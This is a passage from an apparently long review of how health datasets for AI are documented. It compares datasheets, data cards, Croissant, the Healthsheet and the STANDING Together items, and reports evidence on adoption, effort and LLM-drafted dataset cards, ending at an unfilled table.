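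Hutchinson and colleagues recommend treating a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent", which is sensible for medical data but takes a lot of work. Heinke and colleagues found no public dataset documented this way. Their search mainly covered published papers and GitHub, a site for sharing code, so it could have missed internal documents at companies and hospitals. The method best suits a team that has not yet collected its data. A team that starts after release can still write the testing report and maintenance plan, but would have to reconstruct the diary from memory.

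### Records that software can read

Most dataset documentation consists of ordinary sentences, which programs cannot reliably compare or check. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by introducing a format in which a text file of named fields accompanies the dataset. The file uses the vocabulary of schema.org, which search engines already use to interpret web pages.

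A Croissant record has four kinds of content: general information, such as the licence; a list of files; the tables or other groups of records in those files, with the name and type of each field; and details specific to machine learning, such as which column holds the labels and which records belong to the test set. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a name, description, licence, web address, creator, publication date and list of files, along with a few technical declarations. It doesn't require anything about consent, exclusions or who assigned the labels, so a table of patient data of unknown origin could have a valid record.

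#### Search and automatic checks

By February 2026, about 700,000 datasets had a Croissant record, according to MLCommons (2026), the consortium that maintains the format. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three large collections of datasets, embed the records. Google's Dataset Search has let users search for Croissant datasets since the format's launch, as Google Research announced in *Croissant*.

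The records also let software check whether a downloaded file matches the version described. A record can include a checksum for each file, which is a string of characters calculated from the file's contents. If the file changes, the checksum no longer matches. For datasets that keep growing, which the datasheet handles poorly, the specification advises creators to mark the dataset as live and omit checksums for files that are still changing. A matching checksum shows only that the file is the one described, not that its data come from real patients.

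Version 1.1, published in January 2026, added fields for provenance and permitted use. Creators can link a file or a single record to its source, the processing steps and the people or software responsible. They can also attach standard consent tags, such as "General Research Use", so that a program can screen out datasets whose terms don't permit a project.

Hospitals often cannot upload patient data to the websites that generate these records. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs on the hospital's own computers. It reads the files to work out their structure, and a person supplies the description, licence, citation and creators. For the full version of MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, it produced a valid record in 13.3 seconds. Writing a record by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes.

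The tool records a dataset's structure accurately. In a test on 25 datasets from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, it produced valid records for 24, and its field types agreed with those in the creators' records 97.9% of the time. When the researchers removed a file or renamed a column, validation against the record detected the change. But no tool of this kind can determine from the files whether a "sex" column means sex at birth or reported gender. Al Attrach and colleagues conclude that Croissant does not cover collection methods or how the patient group was defined, and that datasheets and data cards are still necessary.

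#### Fields for responsible use

An extension, Croissant-RAI, fills some of these gaps. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) lists five needs it was designed to meet: describing a dataset's life cycle, its labelling, any community participation in making it, its safety and fairness, and its compliance with regulation. The labelling fields, for example, can record the instructions given to annotators and the annotators' demographics. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* also includes fields named "dataBiases" and "dataLimitations". NeurIPS (2026) made this kind of metadata compulsory for dataset submissions to its Evaluations and Datasets Track.

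Many of these fields hold free text, which can be very brief. Al Attrach and colleagues give an example for a small public sample of MIMIC-IV in which the entry for limitations is "Demo subset; not for clinical decisions". A program can check that the field is filled in, but not that the entry is adequate. Authors can write longer entries, but a form with short fields encourages short answers. For ethnicity in RAMSEs, an entry of only "47.4% missing" would omit the team's reasons for thinking that the gaps are not random.

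Other projects turn the datasheet into fields. *Datasheets for Healthcare AI* (Siddik and Pandit, 2024) describes one of them, Open Datasheets, as a machine-readable format meant to make datasets easier to find and use, but without additional information on risk assessment or regulation. Siddik and Pandit's own Healthcare AI Datasheet has 55 fields, including the likelihood of particular kinds of bias, the risk of re-identifying patients and the laws that apply. Fixed terms for likelihood would let a hospital filter datasets automatically, though a rating of "low" is hard to trust without the reasons for it. Siddik and Pandit tested their format on hypothetical datasets because they found no suitable real ones on Kaggle or Hugging Face; most datasets there lacked even basic documentation.

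### Choosing a format

For a health dataset that outsiders will use, a sensible minimum is a datasheet or data card with full written answers, plus a Croissant record so that people can find the data and check the files. A nutrition label is worth adding if many users will have similar purposes.

| Format | Main audience | Effort | Detail | Can software read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Researchers considering a released dataset | High: 56 questions, mostly open | High, with reasons in prose | Only as ordinary text |
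| Data card | Mixed readers in an organisation with many datasets | High: about 20 hours in one case | Layered, from simple choices to full explanations | Partly, if authors use an online form with fixed fields |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | Data scientists with a particular use in mind | Fairly high: 51 questions | Brief, centred on known risks | Yes, according to Siddik and Pandit |
| Accountability documentation | Teams building a dataset, and their reviewers | Very high: five documents over the dataset's life | Very high on decisions and tests | Only as ordinary text |
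| Croissant | Search engines, loading tools and people looking for data | Low: seconds to minutes | High on files and columns, low on patients and methods | Yes |
| Croissant with responsible-AI fields | The same, plus conference and compliance reviewers | Moderate: people must write the extra answers | Depends on the author | Yes, but it cannot judge the free text |
| Healthcare AI Datasheet | Health developers who must assess legal and bias risks | Moderate to high: 55 fields | Broad, mostly in short entries | Yes |

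## What documentation of health data must add

The general forms suit datasets collected for machine learning, such as photographs or film reviews. But hospital staff create records to treat patients, and researchers may turn those records into a dataset years later. Rostamzadeh and colleagues reviewed the datasheet's questions for use with health data and found several where a correct answer would leave out something important.

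Health records can have several levels. A patient may have several hospital admissions, each lasting days and producing several kinds of scan. The datasheet has a question about what one instance represents but no place to describe these levels. The word "instance" is also ambiguous. Bottomly, Suciu and colleagues (2026) compared several documentation forms in *Biomedical Data Manifest* and found that DescribeML used "instance" for a group of attributes, while others used it for a single observation. It is safer to name each level and give the number of items in it, as the RAMSEs paper does for patients, eyes and scans.

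Hospital datasets also tend to come without a predefined task. MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, has no labels, so researchers derive their own, as they must for triage in RAMSEs. Some of these labeled versions become popular, but the original datasheet doesn't cover them.

Gaps and errors in health data often have medical or social causes too. Patients stop attending, skip survey questions or can't operate the equipment. Measurements that look objective may depend on judgement. For example, Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that staff often underestimate the pain of Black patients.

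Privacy law does not fill these gaps. HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, doesn't require an ethics review of data collection and sets no limits on the use of de-identified data. Knowing that a dataset complies with HIPAA therefore does little to help users judge whether it suits their purpose.

### The Healthsheet

Rostamzadeh and colleagues reviewed the research literature, drafted an adaptation of the datasheet and discussed it with their 21 experts. The experts received the material at least three days before their interviews, which lasted from 30 minutes to three hours. The team also tried the questions on three public datasets: MIMIC-III; MSOAC, which contains clinical trial data on multiple sclerosis; and Floodlight, which contains smartphone test results from people with the same disease. They first answered the original datasheet's questions and noted what these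 missed, then later answered those in the finished Healthsheet.

The experts disagreed most about whether to ask for the demographics of the team that made a dataset. Those in favour argued that researchers' backgrounds may influence which diseases they study. Sickle cell disease, which mainly affects Black people, receives far less funding than cystic fibrosis, which is similarly severe and mainly affects white people. One expert replied that a cystic fibrosis dataset would contain the same data whoever made it. Most experts wanted to keep the question. The paper proposes two versions, one on demographics and one on background and expertise, but the template printed with it includes only the second. The second version is easier to defend because anyone using a set of skin photographs would want to know whether clinicians had helped to make it.

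Heinke and colleagues count 83 questions in 11 sections. The table lists the main additions, with the answers Rostamzadeh and colleagues gave for MIMIC-III.

| Topic | What the Healthsheet asks | Answer for MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | What changed between versions, and why? | Covers 2001 to 2012; the previous version stopped at 2008 |
| Patients | How many people do the data represent? | 46,520 |
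| Inclusion criteria | Who could take part, and how did the team recruit them? | Not found |
| Language and disability | Which languages did staff or apps use? Could disabled people take part? | Probably spoken communication; nothing found on languages or disability |
| Countries | Where did the team collect the data? | United States, at one hospital |
| Devices | Which machines and models produced the data? | Not found |
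| Demographic categories | Who assigned them, and did patients know? | Percentages by sex and ethnicity, but little on how staff obtained them |
| Re-identification | What stops someone from working out who a patient is? | Shifted dates, after removal of names and other identifiers |
| Labels | Who assigned them, by what definition, and how far did people agree? | Blank, because this version has no labels |

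The questions on disability came partly from the multiple sclerosis datasets. The disease can cause tremor and poor sight, which make a phone app hard to use, so a dataset of app results may omit the patients with the worst symptoms. A question about confounding follows from those about devices. If a hospital scans healthy people on one machine and sick people on another, a model can score well by recognising the machine.

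The Healthsheet's labelling questions are the most detailed. They distinguish a confirmed label, such as a cancer diagnosis backed by a biopsy, from a proxy computed from other data. If people assigned the labels, the questions cover how many of them judged each record, how often they agreed, how they settled disagreements, how long they took and what they earned. In the care-management case, the question about proxies could have exposed the use of cost in place of need, if the dataset's creators had recognised cost as a proxy.

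Many of the MIMIC-III answers are "could not be found", as one would expect when outsiders write them. Other answers have problems that are harder to notice. The device question has no answer, although the document elsewhere names the two systems that recorded the data, Philips CareVue and iMDsoft MetaVision. The team answered the question about excluded records with criteria for MIMIC-IV patients coming off breathing tubes, apparently from a later study. Those criteria don't explain who is missing from MIMIC-III. Rostamzadeh and colleagues sensibly recommend that a dataset's owners check any Healthsheet written by others.

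### How STANDING Together chose its recommendations

The STANDING Together recommendations list what documentation should contain and leave the format to the dataset's creators. Eighteen of the 29 recommendations concern documentation, and the other 11 are for people who use the data to build or test medical AI.

Alderman and colleagues developed their recommendations with the Delphi method, in which a panel votes on proposals, comments on them, and votes again on revised versions. The team first drafted 30 items from a review of existing guidance and a survey. In the online rounds, participants rated each item on a five-point scale from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". The team would drop an item only if at least 75% of voters chose one of the two "exclude" options.

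The first round, in autumn 2022, had 194 participants from 25 countries, and the second had 106. A public consultation then produced one more item, and 71 people voted on it in a third round. No item reached the threshold for removal.

Twenty-six people, including clinicians, data scientists, regulators, journal editors and patients, met in Birmingham for two days in June 2023. They discussed each item, edited the wording on a shared screen and voted. An item now needed at least 70% of votes to stay, and the participants reopened the discussion if 10% or more of them abstained. They removed three items and added one, which left 29 of the 32 candidates (30 drafts, one from the consultation and one from the meeting).

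The thresholds gave the meeting much more power than the online rounds. Online, an item that 74% of voters wanted to exclude would have stayed in, so those rounds could improve the wording but were unlikely to remove anything. The 26 people at the Birmingham meeting made the selection, and seven of them represented the project's own working group or patient committee. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that survey respondents may get tired and accept most items, and that forceful participants can sway a meeting. The process is good evidence that people from many fields consider this information important, but it did not test whether supplying it leads to fairer models.

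### The 18 documentation items

STANDING Together's *Recommendations for diversity, inclusivity, and generalisability in artificial intelligence health technologies* (2023) lists all 18 items in three pages. The article by Alderman and colleagues adds an explanation of each.

| Group | Items | What the documentation should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and purpose | 1.1a–1.1d | Plain-language summary; identifier and access; reasons for creation, uses to avoid, funding and competing interests; where the data arose and what patients were told |
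| Sampling and change over time | 1.1e–1.1f | How the creators selected and combined records; changes in patients, practice or equipment |
| Groups and attributes | 1.2a–1.2c | Who is in the data and who is missing; how staff recorded attributes; groups at risk of worse health |
| Limitations and missing data | 1.3a–1.3c | Known or expected errors; modified or synthetic data; amount, pattern and causes of missing data |
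| Bias from collection and labelling | 1.3d–1.3f | Differences in measurement between groups; exclusion during collection; how labels arose and which are at high risk of bias |
| Ethics and governance | 1.4a–1.4c | Laws, permissions and protection of identity; patient participation; any formal assessment of bias or impact |

#### Origin, sampling and change

Alderman and colleagues distinguish a dataset's origin from its sources. The origin is the setting that first produced the data, such as a hospital or a phone app, and a source is an existing dataset that the creators took records from. A dataset merged from three public x-ray collections has three sources, but its users also need to know which hospitals took the x-rays. The type of origin also matters because a clinical trial's entry criteria exclude some patients, though its forms may record ethnicity more completely than routine care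 does.

Merging datasets can also change what the categories mean. Countries classify ethnicity differently, so creators often combine groups to make the records compatible. They should explain how they made those decisions under item 1.1e.

Creators should document changes over time, including those they expect but haven't proved. They often know things that users would struggle to work out from the files. For example, the hospital behind MIMIC-III switched from CareVue to MetaVision in 2008, but users can't sort the records by year because the creators shifted all the dates to protect patients. Where the creators could not merge data from the two systems, they added a suffix to show which one it came from.

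#### Groups and missing data

STANDING Together began as a project on race and ethnicity, but its final items do not prescribe a list of attributes to report. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, explain that such categories depend heavily on culture, so dataset creators need to choose the ones that matter in their setting. Caste, for instance, affects health only in some countries. But two teams can then follow the same item and report different attributes, which makes their datasets harder to compare.

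Creators should also report how many values are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". These have different meanings. For example, "unknown" can mean that nobody asked the patient, while "prefer not to say" means that the patient declined to answer.

An overall figure for missing data can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a dataset has 900 patients from one ethnic group and 100 from another, and a blood test result is missing for 18 of the first group and 32 of the second. The overall rate is only 5%, but the group rates are 2% and 32%. Under item 1.3c, documentation should report such differences and their causes, which might include the cost of travelling to the hospital. It should also state whether the dataset's creators filled any gaps with estimates.

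Item 1.3b covers whether any of the data are synthetic. The people who uploaded the stroke and diabetes tables to Kaggle could have settled much of the dispute about those tables by reporting this truthfully.

#### Bias in measurement and labels

Alderman and colleagues illustrate measurement bias with the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip. Compared with the standard laboratory test of blood from an artery, oximeters overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin.

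*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* compared the two methods in 903 intensive care patients in England, using five fingertip models from a national scheme for monitoring COVID patients at home. The researchers collected 11,018 pairs of readings and measured skin tone with a handheld instrument. All five models overestimated oxygen at lower levels, where errors are most dangerous.

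Such an error can easily end up in a label. A team might train a model to detect low oxygen and label every patient with an oximeter reading above 92% as normal. A patient whose true level is 87% but whose reading is 93% would then get the wrong label. If this happens more often to people with dark skin, the model will learn to miss low oxygen in them more often. Its test results may still look good, because the test labels contain the same error.

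An entry such as "oxygen saturation, by pulse oximeter" would be accurate, and many readers would accept it, but under items 1.3d and 1.3f the creators would also describe the known bias, the patients it affects, and what they had done about it. Ideally they would name the oximeter models and state whether the dataset includes arterial blood results, which a user could compare with the oximeter readings to measure the error. A column for ethnicity would help only a little, since skin tone varies widely within ethnic groups.

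Under item 1.3f, creators should highlight labels that rely on proxies. Alderman and colleagues explain this item with the example of health-care cost used as a proxy for need, which addresses the fault in the care-management algorithm more directly than the Healthsheet does.

#### Ethics and governance

Under item 1.4a, creators state which data protection laws they have followed. Gebru and colleagues had dropped questions of this kind. Creators can make the answer more useful by adding who approved the dataset, when, and under what reference number, and how they protected patients' identities. The item also covers data sovereignty, the right of communities, especially Indigenous peoples, to control data about themselves.

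Under item 1.4b, creators describe what patient groups contributed and whether the team shared its findings with the people whose data were included. Item 1.4c applies only if somebody has already assessed the dataset for bias or social impact. If nobody has, "none conducted" is a better answer than a blank.

### Reporting attributes while protecting patients

To check whether a model works equally well for patients of different religions, a user needs to know each patient's religion. But every added attribute makes patients easier to identify, particularly if the attribute is rare or if someone can link the records to another dataset. Alderman and colleagues point out that in some countries, revealing a person's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution.

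De-identified records can still contain a lot of personal detail. MIMIC-III has no names, addresses or true dates, but it includes patients' insurance, language, religion, marital status, ethnicity and gender. Its creators limit the risk by requiring users to take a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement.

Item 1.2c of STANDING Together recommends providing aggregate figures if individual data could identify or endanger people. For example, a dataset's documentation might state that 3% of patients are refugees without marking which ones. Alderman and colleagues also want dataset creators to document how they assessed the risk and why they chose their precautions.

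Aggregate figures show who is in a dataset, but users can't calculate a model's accuracy for each group without knowing which group each test record belongs to. More detailed tables help somewhat. *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness*, a set of questions for rating biomedical datasets, asks for the size of each group and how groups relate to other important variables, such as the diagnosis a model will predict. A user could then see, for example, that only four of the hundreds of Black patients in a dataset have the disease. To learn the model's accuracy for each group, the user would still need help from the hospital that holds the records, which could run the model on them and return only the totals.

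Detailed tables also reintroduce some privacy risk. RAMSEs has only one patient with recorded retinal damage from hydroxychloroquine. If a table also gave that patient's age and ethnicity, an acquaintance who knew of the diagnosis might recognise the entry and learn something new from it. Creators can merge small categories to prevent this, but Alderman and colleagues warn that labels such as "other" can hide whole groups. For hospital data, the best compromise is probably to publish broad totals and let approved researchers use individual attributes on a secure platform.

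The Healthsheet covers the risk that someone could identify individuals in the data less well than the datasheet it was based on. Heinke and colleagues found that this risk was the only item requested in the datasheet and in no other form. The Healthsheet includes a question about what precautions the creators took, which is useful, but readers can't tell from a list of precautions how much risk remains.

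### How much of this the existing forms cover

To compare the five forms, Heinke and colleagues converted the forms' questions into "metadata elements", each describing one piece of information. They split a datasheet question about how the dataset will be distributed and whether it has a permanent identifier into two elements. They merged two Dataset Nutrition Label questions, about who funds the collection of the data and who funds its management, into one. This produced 138 elements, 76 of which appear in only one form.

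| Form | Elements | Found in no other form |
|---|---|---|
| Healthsheet | 67 | 12 |
| Data card | 53 | 28 |
| Accountability documentation | 49 | 21 |
| Datasheet | 47 | 1 |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 43 | 14 |

The Healthsheet contains 46 of the datasheet's 47 elements and adds 21. Twelve of these are unique to the Healthsheet, including the number of patients, inclusion criteria, languages, countries and measures against re-identification.

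Heinke and colleagues divided the STANDING Together documentation items in the same way, into 51 elements. The Healthsheet covers the most, 29, and the data card template covers the fewest, 16. The data card's low figure reflects its different purpose, since its unique elements are largely technical, such as statistics for each field and the handling of outliers.

Thirteen of the 51 elements appear in none of the forms. The paper names three:

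- competing interests among the dataset's creators;
- attempts to reduce bias;
- bias that the labelling process may have introduced.

The complete list is in a spreadsheet that accompanies the paper. The other nine of the 22 elements missing from the Healthsheet appear in at least one of the remaining forms.

These counts depend on judgement. Six annotators each divided one document into elements, and the group discussed the results until they agreed. They also used software to find elements with similar wording, and merged duplicates by hand. A different group might have divided the documents differently. For example, the Healthsheet includes a question about whether subjective information could make labels inconsistent, which some readers would count as a question about labelling bias. Bottomly and colleagues did a similar exercise with only three forms, the Healthsheet, data cards and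 DescribeML. They found 136 fields, then reduced them to 100 by merging related fields and removing those about models. The counts also give every element the same weight, so a list of keywords counts as much as a competing interest.

The exact figures are less certain than the broad finding that a completed Healthsheet leaves a substantial part of STANDING Together unanswered, and that no other form would do better. Alderman and colleagues recommend using a datasheet or Healthsheet alongside the STANDING Together items, because those forms cover matters other than bias.

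### Combining a form with the missing items

Laws and Cockburn note that STANDING Together still lacks accompanying tools and documentation standards, so for now dataset creators have to combine it with the Healthsheet themselves. The simplest way is to start with the Healthsheet and list the 18 STANDING Together items beside it in a spreadsheet. For each part of an item, the team notes which Healthsheet question covers it and adds a question if none does. Publishing the spreadsheet with the documentation also helps readers find the answer to a particular item.

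Documentation of health data will need at least four more questions: one for each missing element that Heinke and colleagues name, plus the datasheet's question about identification. The answers below are for an imaginary dataset of oximeter readings.

| Question to add | Example of a useful answer |
|---|---|
| Do any of the creators have competing interests? | One creator works for the company that made the oximeters. |
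| How might the labelling process have introduced bias? | We defined low oxygen by oximeter reading, which probably misses more cases among patients with darker skin. |
| What did the creators do to reduce each known bias, and how well did it work? | We used arterial blood results for the 1,200 patients who had them. The other 6,800 labels are uncorrected. |
| Could anyone identify a patient, directly or by linking the data to other records? | Possibly. Eleven patients have rare diagnoses, so we replaced these with broader categories. |

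No single person is likely to be able to answer every documentation question. Bottomly and colleagues asked 23 people at American cancer research centres to rate 83 documentation fields. Data managers and computational researchers rated agreement between labellers as important, while clinicians and laboratory scientists rated it low and gave more weight than the first group to unsuitable uses of the data. Only 12 fields were both important to the two groups and clear to nearly everyone in them. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a team should divide the questions by expertise and define the terms before writing.

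Some participants also felt that the labelling questions belonged in model documentation, since general research datasets often have no labels. That is reasonable for a collection of raw scans. But if a dataset includes diagnosis codes, later users will probably train models on them, so its creators should at least explain who entered the codes and why.

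## The cost of documentation and how often it is done

One of the few published accounts of the effort involved concerns AI-READI, a type 2 diabetes dataset in the US National Institutes of Health's Bridge2AI programme. Heinke and colleagues prepared a Healthsheet for it, which took more than 15 people over two months. They do not report the total working hours. Most of those people probably fitted the task around other work, so the two months reflect elapsed time better than labour.

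AI-READI is harder to document than most datasets. Bridge2AI's *AI READI (Claude Code Synthesized)*, a datasheet drafted by an AI model, lists retinal images, heart recordings, blood tests, survey answers, wearable device readings and home air quality measurements. Someone has to explain the instruments and gaps for each type of data. A hospital releasing one kind of scan from one clinic should need fewer people, but the work would probably still take longer than the 20 hours a Google team spent on a data card for biographies.

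The work also recurs. AI-READI is still enrolling participants, and each version of the dataset has its own version of the documentation.

### Who should write what, and when

Heinke and colleagues do not list the roles of the 15 people. For a typical hospital dataset, a sensible division of the work would be:

| Topic | Who probably knows the answer | When to write it down |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, funding and competing interests | Project lead | Before collection |
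| Who could take part, who declined and what patients were told | Clinic or recruitment staff, with the ethics office | During recruitment |
| Machines, settings and changes in practice | Clinicians and technicians at each site | Whenever something changes |
| Labels and disagreements about them | The person who wrote the labelling instructions | During labelling |
| Exclusions, cleaning and missing values | Data manager | After each step |
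| Access, privacy risk and corrections | Data protection staff and the repository | Before release |

One person should also edit the answers, because they will differ in style and some will contradict each other. In a small team, the same person may fill several rows.

Starting documentation early, as Gebru and colleagues advise, also saves work. A team that starts after release may find several competing versions of its data and no record of how it obtained the data. *From Reflection to Repair* mentions both problems. If the data already exist, the team should begin with the questions whose answers depend on people's memories, such as why a clinic stopped using a scanner.

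### How many completed forms exist

Heinke and colleagues also searched for completed copies of the five forms they compared. They checked the papers that introduced each form and the papers that cited those, then searched GitHub for the wording of a few questions from each form, and added documents they came across by chance. This produced 3,077 resources. A program discarded many that rarely or never used the form's name, and the team screened 919 by hand. They report finding 260 documents, which describe 254 datasets. Only 18 of the documents were for health data.

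| Form | Documents found | For health datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 176 | 11 |
| Data card | 55 | 1 |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 24 | 4 |
| Healthsheet | 2 | 2 |
| Accountability documentation | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the rows | 257 | 18 |

The rows add up to 257, three short of the reported total of 260, and the article does not explain the difference. Datasets with more than one document cannot account for it, because the total is a count of documents. An exact figure would require counting the entries in the spreadsheet published with the article.

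The counts are also about two years older than the article, which appeared in May 2026. The list of citing papers dates from 18 March 2024 and the GitHub search from September 2024, so the counts exclude anything written since then, including the RAMSEs paper.

The datasheet paper had 1,888 citations at the time. Heinke and colleagues analysed 1,332 of the citing papers, keeping only English-language journal articles that their university library could supply. The team read in full the 246 papers that used the word "datasheet" or "datasheets" at least twice. Of these, 64 contained or mentioned a datasheet for an actual dataset, just under 5% of the 1,332 analysed.

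This 5% is not a compliance rate, because many papers cite the datasheet to make a point about transparency and have no new dataset to document. The search will also have missed internal documents and some datasheets with reworded questions or with answers written as continuous prose.

No one counted how many health datasets existed, so the 18 documents cannot be given as a percentage of the total, but 18 is still a very small number.

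### What creators and users think of the forms

Between July and September 2024, Heinke and colleagues surveyed 29 people who create health datasets, use them to develop AI, or both. Each participant read and rated the blank template of a randomly assigned form, and could then do the same for others.

Users rated the forms "useful" or "very useful" in 37 of 45 evaluations, including all of their evaluations of the Healthsheet. Creators were less positive about how easy the forms would be to prepare, with ten of their 24 evaluations neutral and six "difficult". The datasheet was rated easiest, with three of its five evaluations "easy" or "very easy".

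These numbers are too small to rank the forms, and Heinke and colleagues ran no significance tests. They recruited partly through Bridge2AI meetings, an eye research conference and their own contacts, so the participants probably knew more about documentation than most people who work with health data. The creators also judged a blank template, which takes much less work than completing one.

Some participants seem to have read the datasheet quickly, since they listed consent procedures as missing from it when it has several questions about consent. Two of the article's figures also conflict, because it reports that 25 participants (86%) had heard of at least one form but that 27 had heard of the datasheet. The survey is best treated as a source of ideas, as Heinke and colleagues recommend.

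### Missing cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face encourages people who upload data to write a dataset card, which is shorter than a datasheet. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) examined all 6,758 datasets on the site on 4 July 2022 and found that 71.5% had no card or an empty one.

Many of the cards were incomplete. In a random sample of 321 cards that had some content, the licence section was properly filled in on 41%, the section on who had curated the data on 21%, and the section on who had annotated the data on 12%. If the sample was typical, only about 3% of datasets on the site had a card that identified the annotators.

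That count is now out of date because the site has grown enormously, and more recent work measures different things. For *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) collected 6,481 dataset cards from Hugging Face in August 2025. They included only datasets linked to a scientific paper, so their collection cannot be used to estimate how many datasets lack a card. The cards described the structure and collection of the data fairly fully, but included much less about privacy, legal and ethical matters, and limitations. More popular datasets tended to have more complete cards, though the correlation with downloads was modest (0.26).

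*Cost Does Not Buy Impact*, an audit of about 173,000 AI datasets, reports that the share whose creators' institution the auditors could verify fell from 50% in 2010 to 15% in 2025, mainly because of Hugging Face uploads with incomplete authorship details. As a result, a user who finds a gap in a dataset card often has nobody to ask.

### Why so few teams do it

Heinke and colleagues suggest several causes. Documentation takes time and expertise, and they know of no career or funding rewards for it. Most guidance is voluntary, although some laws and journals now have requirements. Researchers also tend to put publishing quickly ahead of sharing and describing their data. These explanations are plausible, but they come from the team's experience and reading, and nobody has tested which matters most.

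The survey suggests a simpler problem, which is that the people who document a dataset are not the ones who benefit. A hospital team spends two months on a Healthsheet, and the main beneficiary may be a developer in another country. If the hospital publishes a paper without the form, it gets the same credit for less work. An honest form may even deter users by revealing problems that a competitor has left undisclosed in its own dataset.

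The designers of the forms bear some responsibility too. *From Reflection to Repair* covers 59 publications, including 51 proposals for documentation tools. Thirty of the 51 did not mention involving users or other stakeholders in the design. Ten involved them, but only two of those described using what they learned. The reviewers also found that designers, when first proposing a tool, generally offered no evidence that it made datasets more transparent or their creators more accountable. Without such evidence, it is hard to persuade a busy clinic to give up staff time for documentation.

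Easier forms would help, but a Healthsheet with half the questions would still need answers from the clinic, the laboratory and the ethics office. Funders and journals could do more by paying for the time documentation takes and checking the completed forms.

### Letting a model write the first draft

Language models can do some of the documentation. Of the 51 tools in the review, 25 relied on people to write everything and 26 automated some or all of the work. Automated tools have become more common in recent years.

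Zhang, Sattari and colleagues' system, AdaQE-CG, drafts a card in two stages. It first divides a dataset's paper into sections and adds the information from its Hugging Face page. For each field of the card, such as data collection, a language model looks for relevant passages and writes an answer. The model then checks what the answer lacks, rewrites its search query and tries again, for up to ten rounds. It stops early if the answer seems complete or if two rounds in a row add little.

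The second stage fills fields that are still empty. The system finds up to ten similar datasets with popular and fairly complete cards, and the model writes an entry based on theirs. It must not borrow facts specific to one dataset, such as contact details, but it may infer intended uses and limitations.

Zhang and colleagues compared the results with cards written by graduate students, who worked from the same kinds of public material. Two AI models and two groups of data science students rated the cards from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including accuracy and usefulness. The table gives the average scores for dataset cards.

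| Rater | Cards written by people | Cards drafted by AdaQE-CG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.31 | 4.47 |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.31 | 4.48 |
| First student group | 3.59 | 3.34 |
| Second student group | 3.70 | 2.74 |

The AI raters preferred the automated cards, while the human raters preferred the human-written ones. For accuracy, the two student groups gave the AdaQE-CG cards 3.31 and 2.60, and both gave the human cards 3.57. The paper's claim that the system "surpasses human-authored data cards" therefore holds only for the AI raters. The human ratings deserve more weight because one of the AI raters, Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite, had also written the automated cards and so was partly rating its own work. The two AI raters also agreed with each other less than the two student groups did.

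Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, built a larger test with 2,541 entries, about half of them for datasets and half for models. For each entry, several language models used a paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page to write a reference card. The model under test sees only the paper and has to produce a card of its own. Its completeness is the share of fields filled in the reference card that it also fills:

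completeness = fields filled in both cards / fields filled in the reference card.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct performed best on dataset cards, filling 70.2% of the fields and receiving an average quality score of 4.30 out of 5 from three AI judges. GPT-5-Mini had the second-highest quality score, 4.06, but filled only 55.6% of the fields. Qwen may have had an advantage because the same model had selected the evidence for the reference cards. Every model scored lower for quality on dataset cards than on cards describing AI models, probably because data is often a side issue in papers.

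Neither test focused on health data. Neither counted false statements, so a hospital cannot use them to predict how many errors a draft will contain. All the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones will probably miss less of a paper's content.

### What no model can find

A better model will not recover a fact that nobody wrote down. For example, clinic staff may have guessed some patients' ethnicity instead of asking, or two radiologists may have settled their disagreements informally, always in favor of the senior one. If no document mentions this, a model can only leave the field blank or make up a plausible answer.

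The MetaGAI scores do not measure this problem. The reference cards come from public documents, so a field those documents don't cover is usually empty in the reference card too, and a model loses no points for leaving it blank. A perfect completeness score would mean only that the model had filled every field that could be filled from the public documents.

Agreement between models does not show that their drafts are reliable. While building the reference cards, Zhang and colleagues had three different models draft each one and measured how similar the drafts were. The drafts were very similar on ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained so little about them. Someone who treated agreement as confirmation would therefore be most confident about the content with the least evidence.

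Filling gaps from other datasets' cards is even riskier. In an example that the AdaQE-CG paper presents as a success, the system filled in an AI model's licence from the cards of similar models. The entry is marked as borrowed and may well be correct, but a licence is a legal fact about one product. The same method could give a hospital dataset a plausible list of limitations that apply to another hospital's patients. Google's teams introduced errors in a similar way when they copied finished data cards by hand.

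Bridge2AI uses models more cautiously. Its *D4D Examples* offers datasheets that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted from project documents, but recommends the versions that experts then checked and refined. According to the programme's *D4D-Core Schema*, each of its data-generating centres now has a curated datasheet.

The choice of source documents matters as much as the choice of model. Bridge2AI's *D4D_-_AI-READI_FAIRHub_v3*, a record based on the information in AI-READI's online repository, gives the number of participants (1,067), but its fields for labels, sampling strategy and missing information are empty. The AI-READI team may well know the answers, since the Healthsheet it completed has questions on all three, but a developer who saw only this record could not tell whether it does.

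For a new health dataset, the safest approach is to give the model every relevant document, including the study protocol, consent form and labelling instructions, on a system approved for confidential material. The model should quote the passage that supports each answer and leave the field blank if it finds no such passage. The editor can then check the quotations and send each blank to the person most likely to know the answer. The team still does some of the reflection that Gebru and colleagues feared automation would remove, because the blanks will often concern decisions that the team never discussed.

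## What laws, journals and repositories require

STANDING Together and the documentation forms are voluntary. Most binding rules on documentation apply to companies that sell AI products. Hospitals and researchers who release data have few such duties now, but this will change in the EU in 2029. The table shows the requirements as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who must comply | Status | Who sees the document |
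|---|---|---|---|
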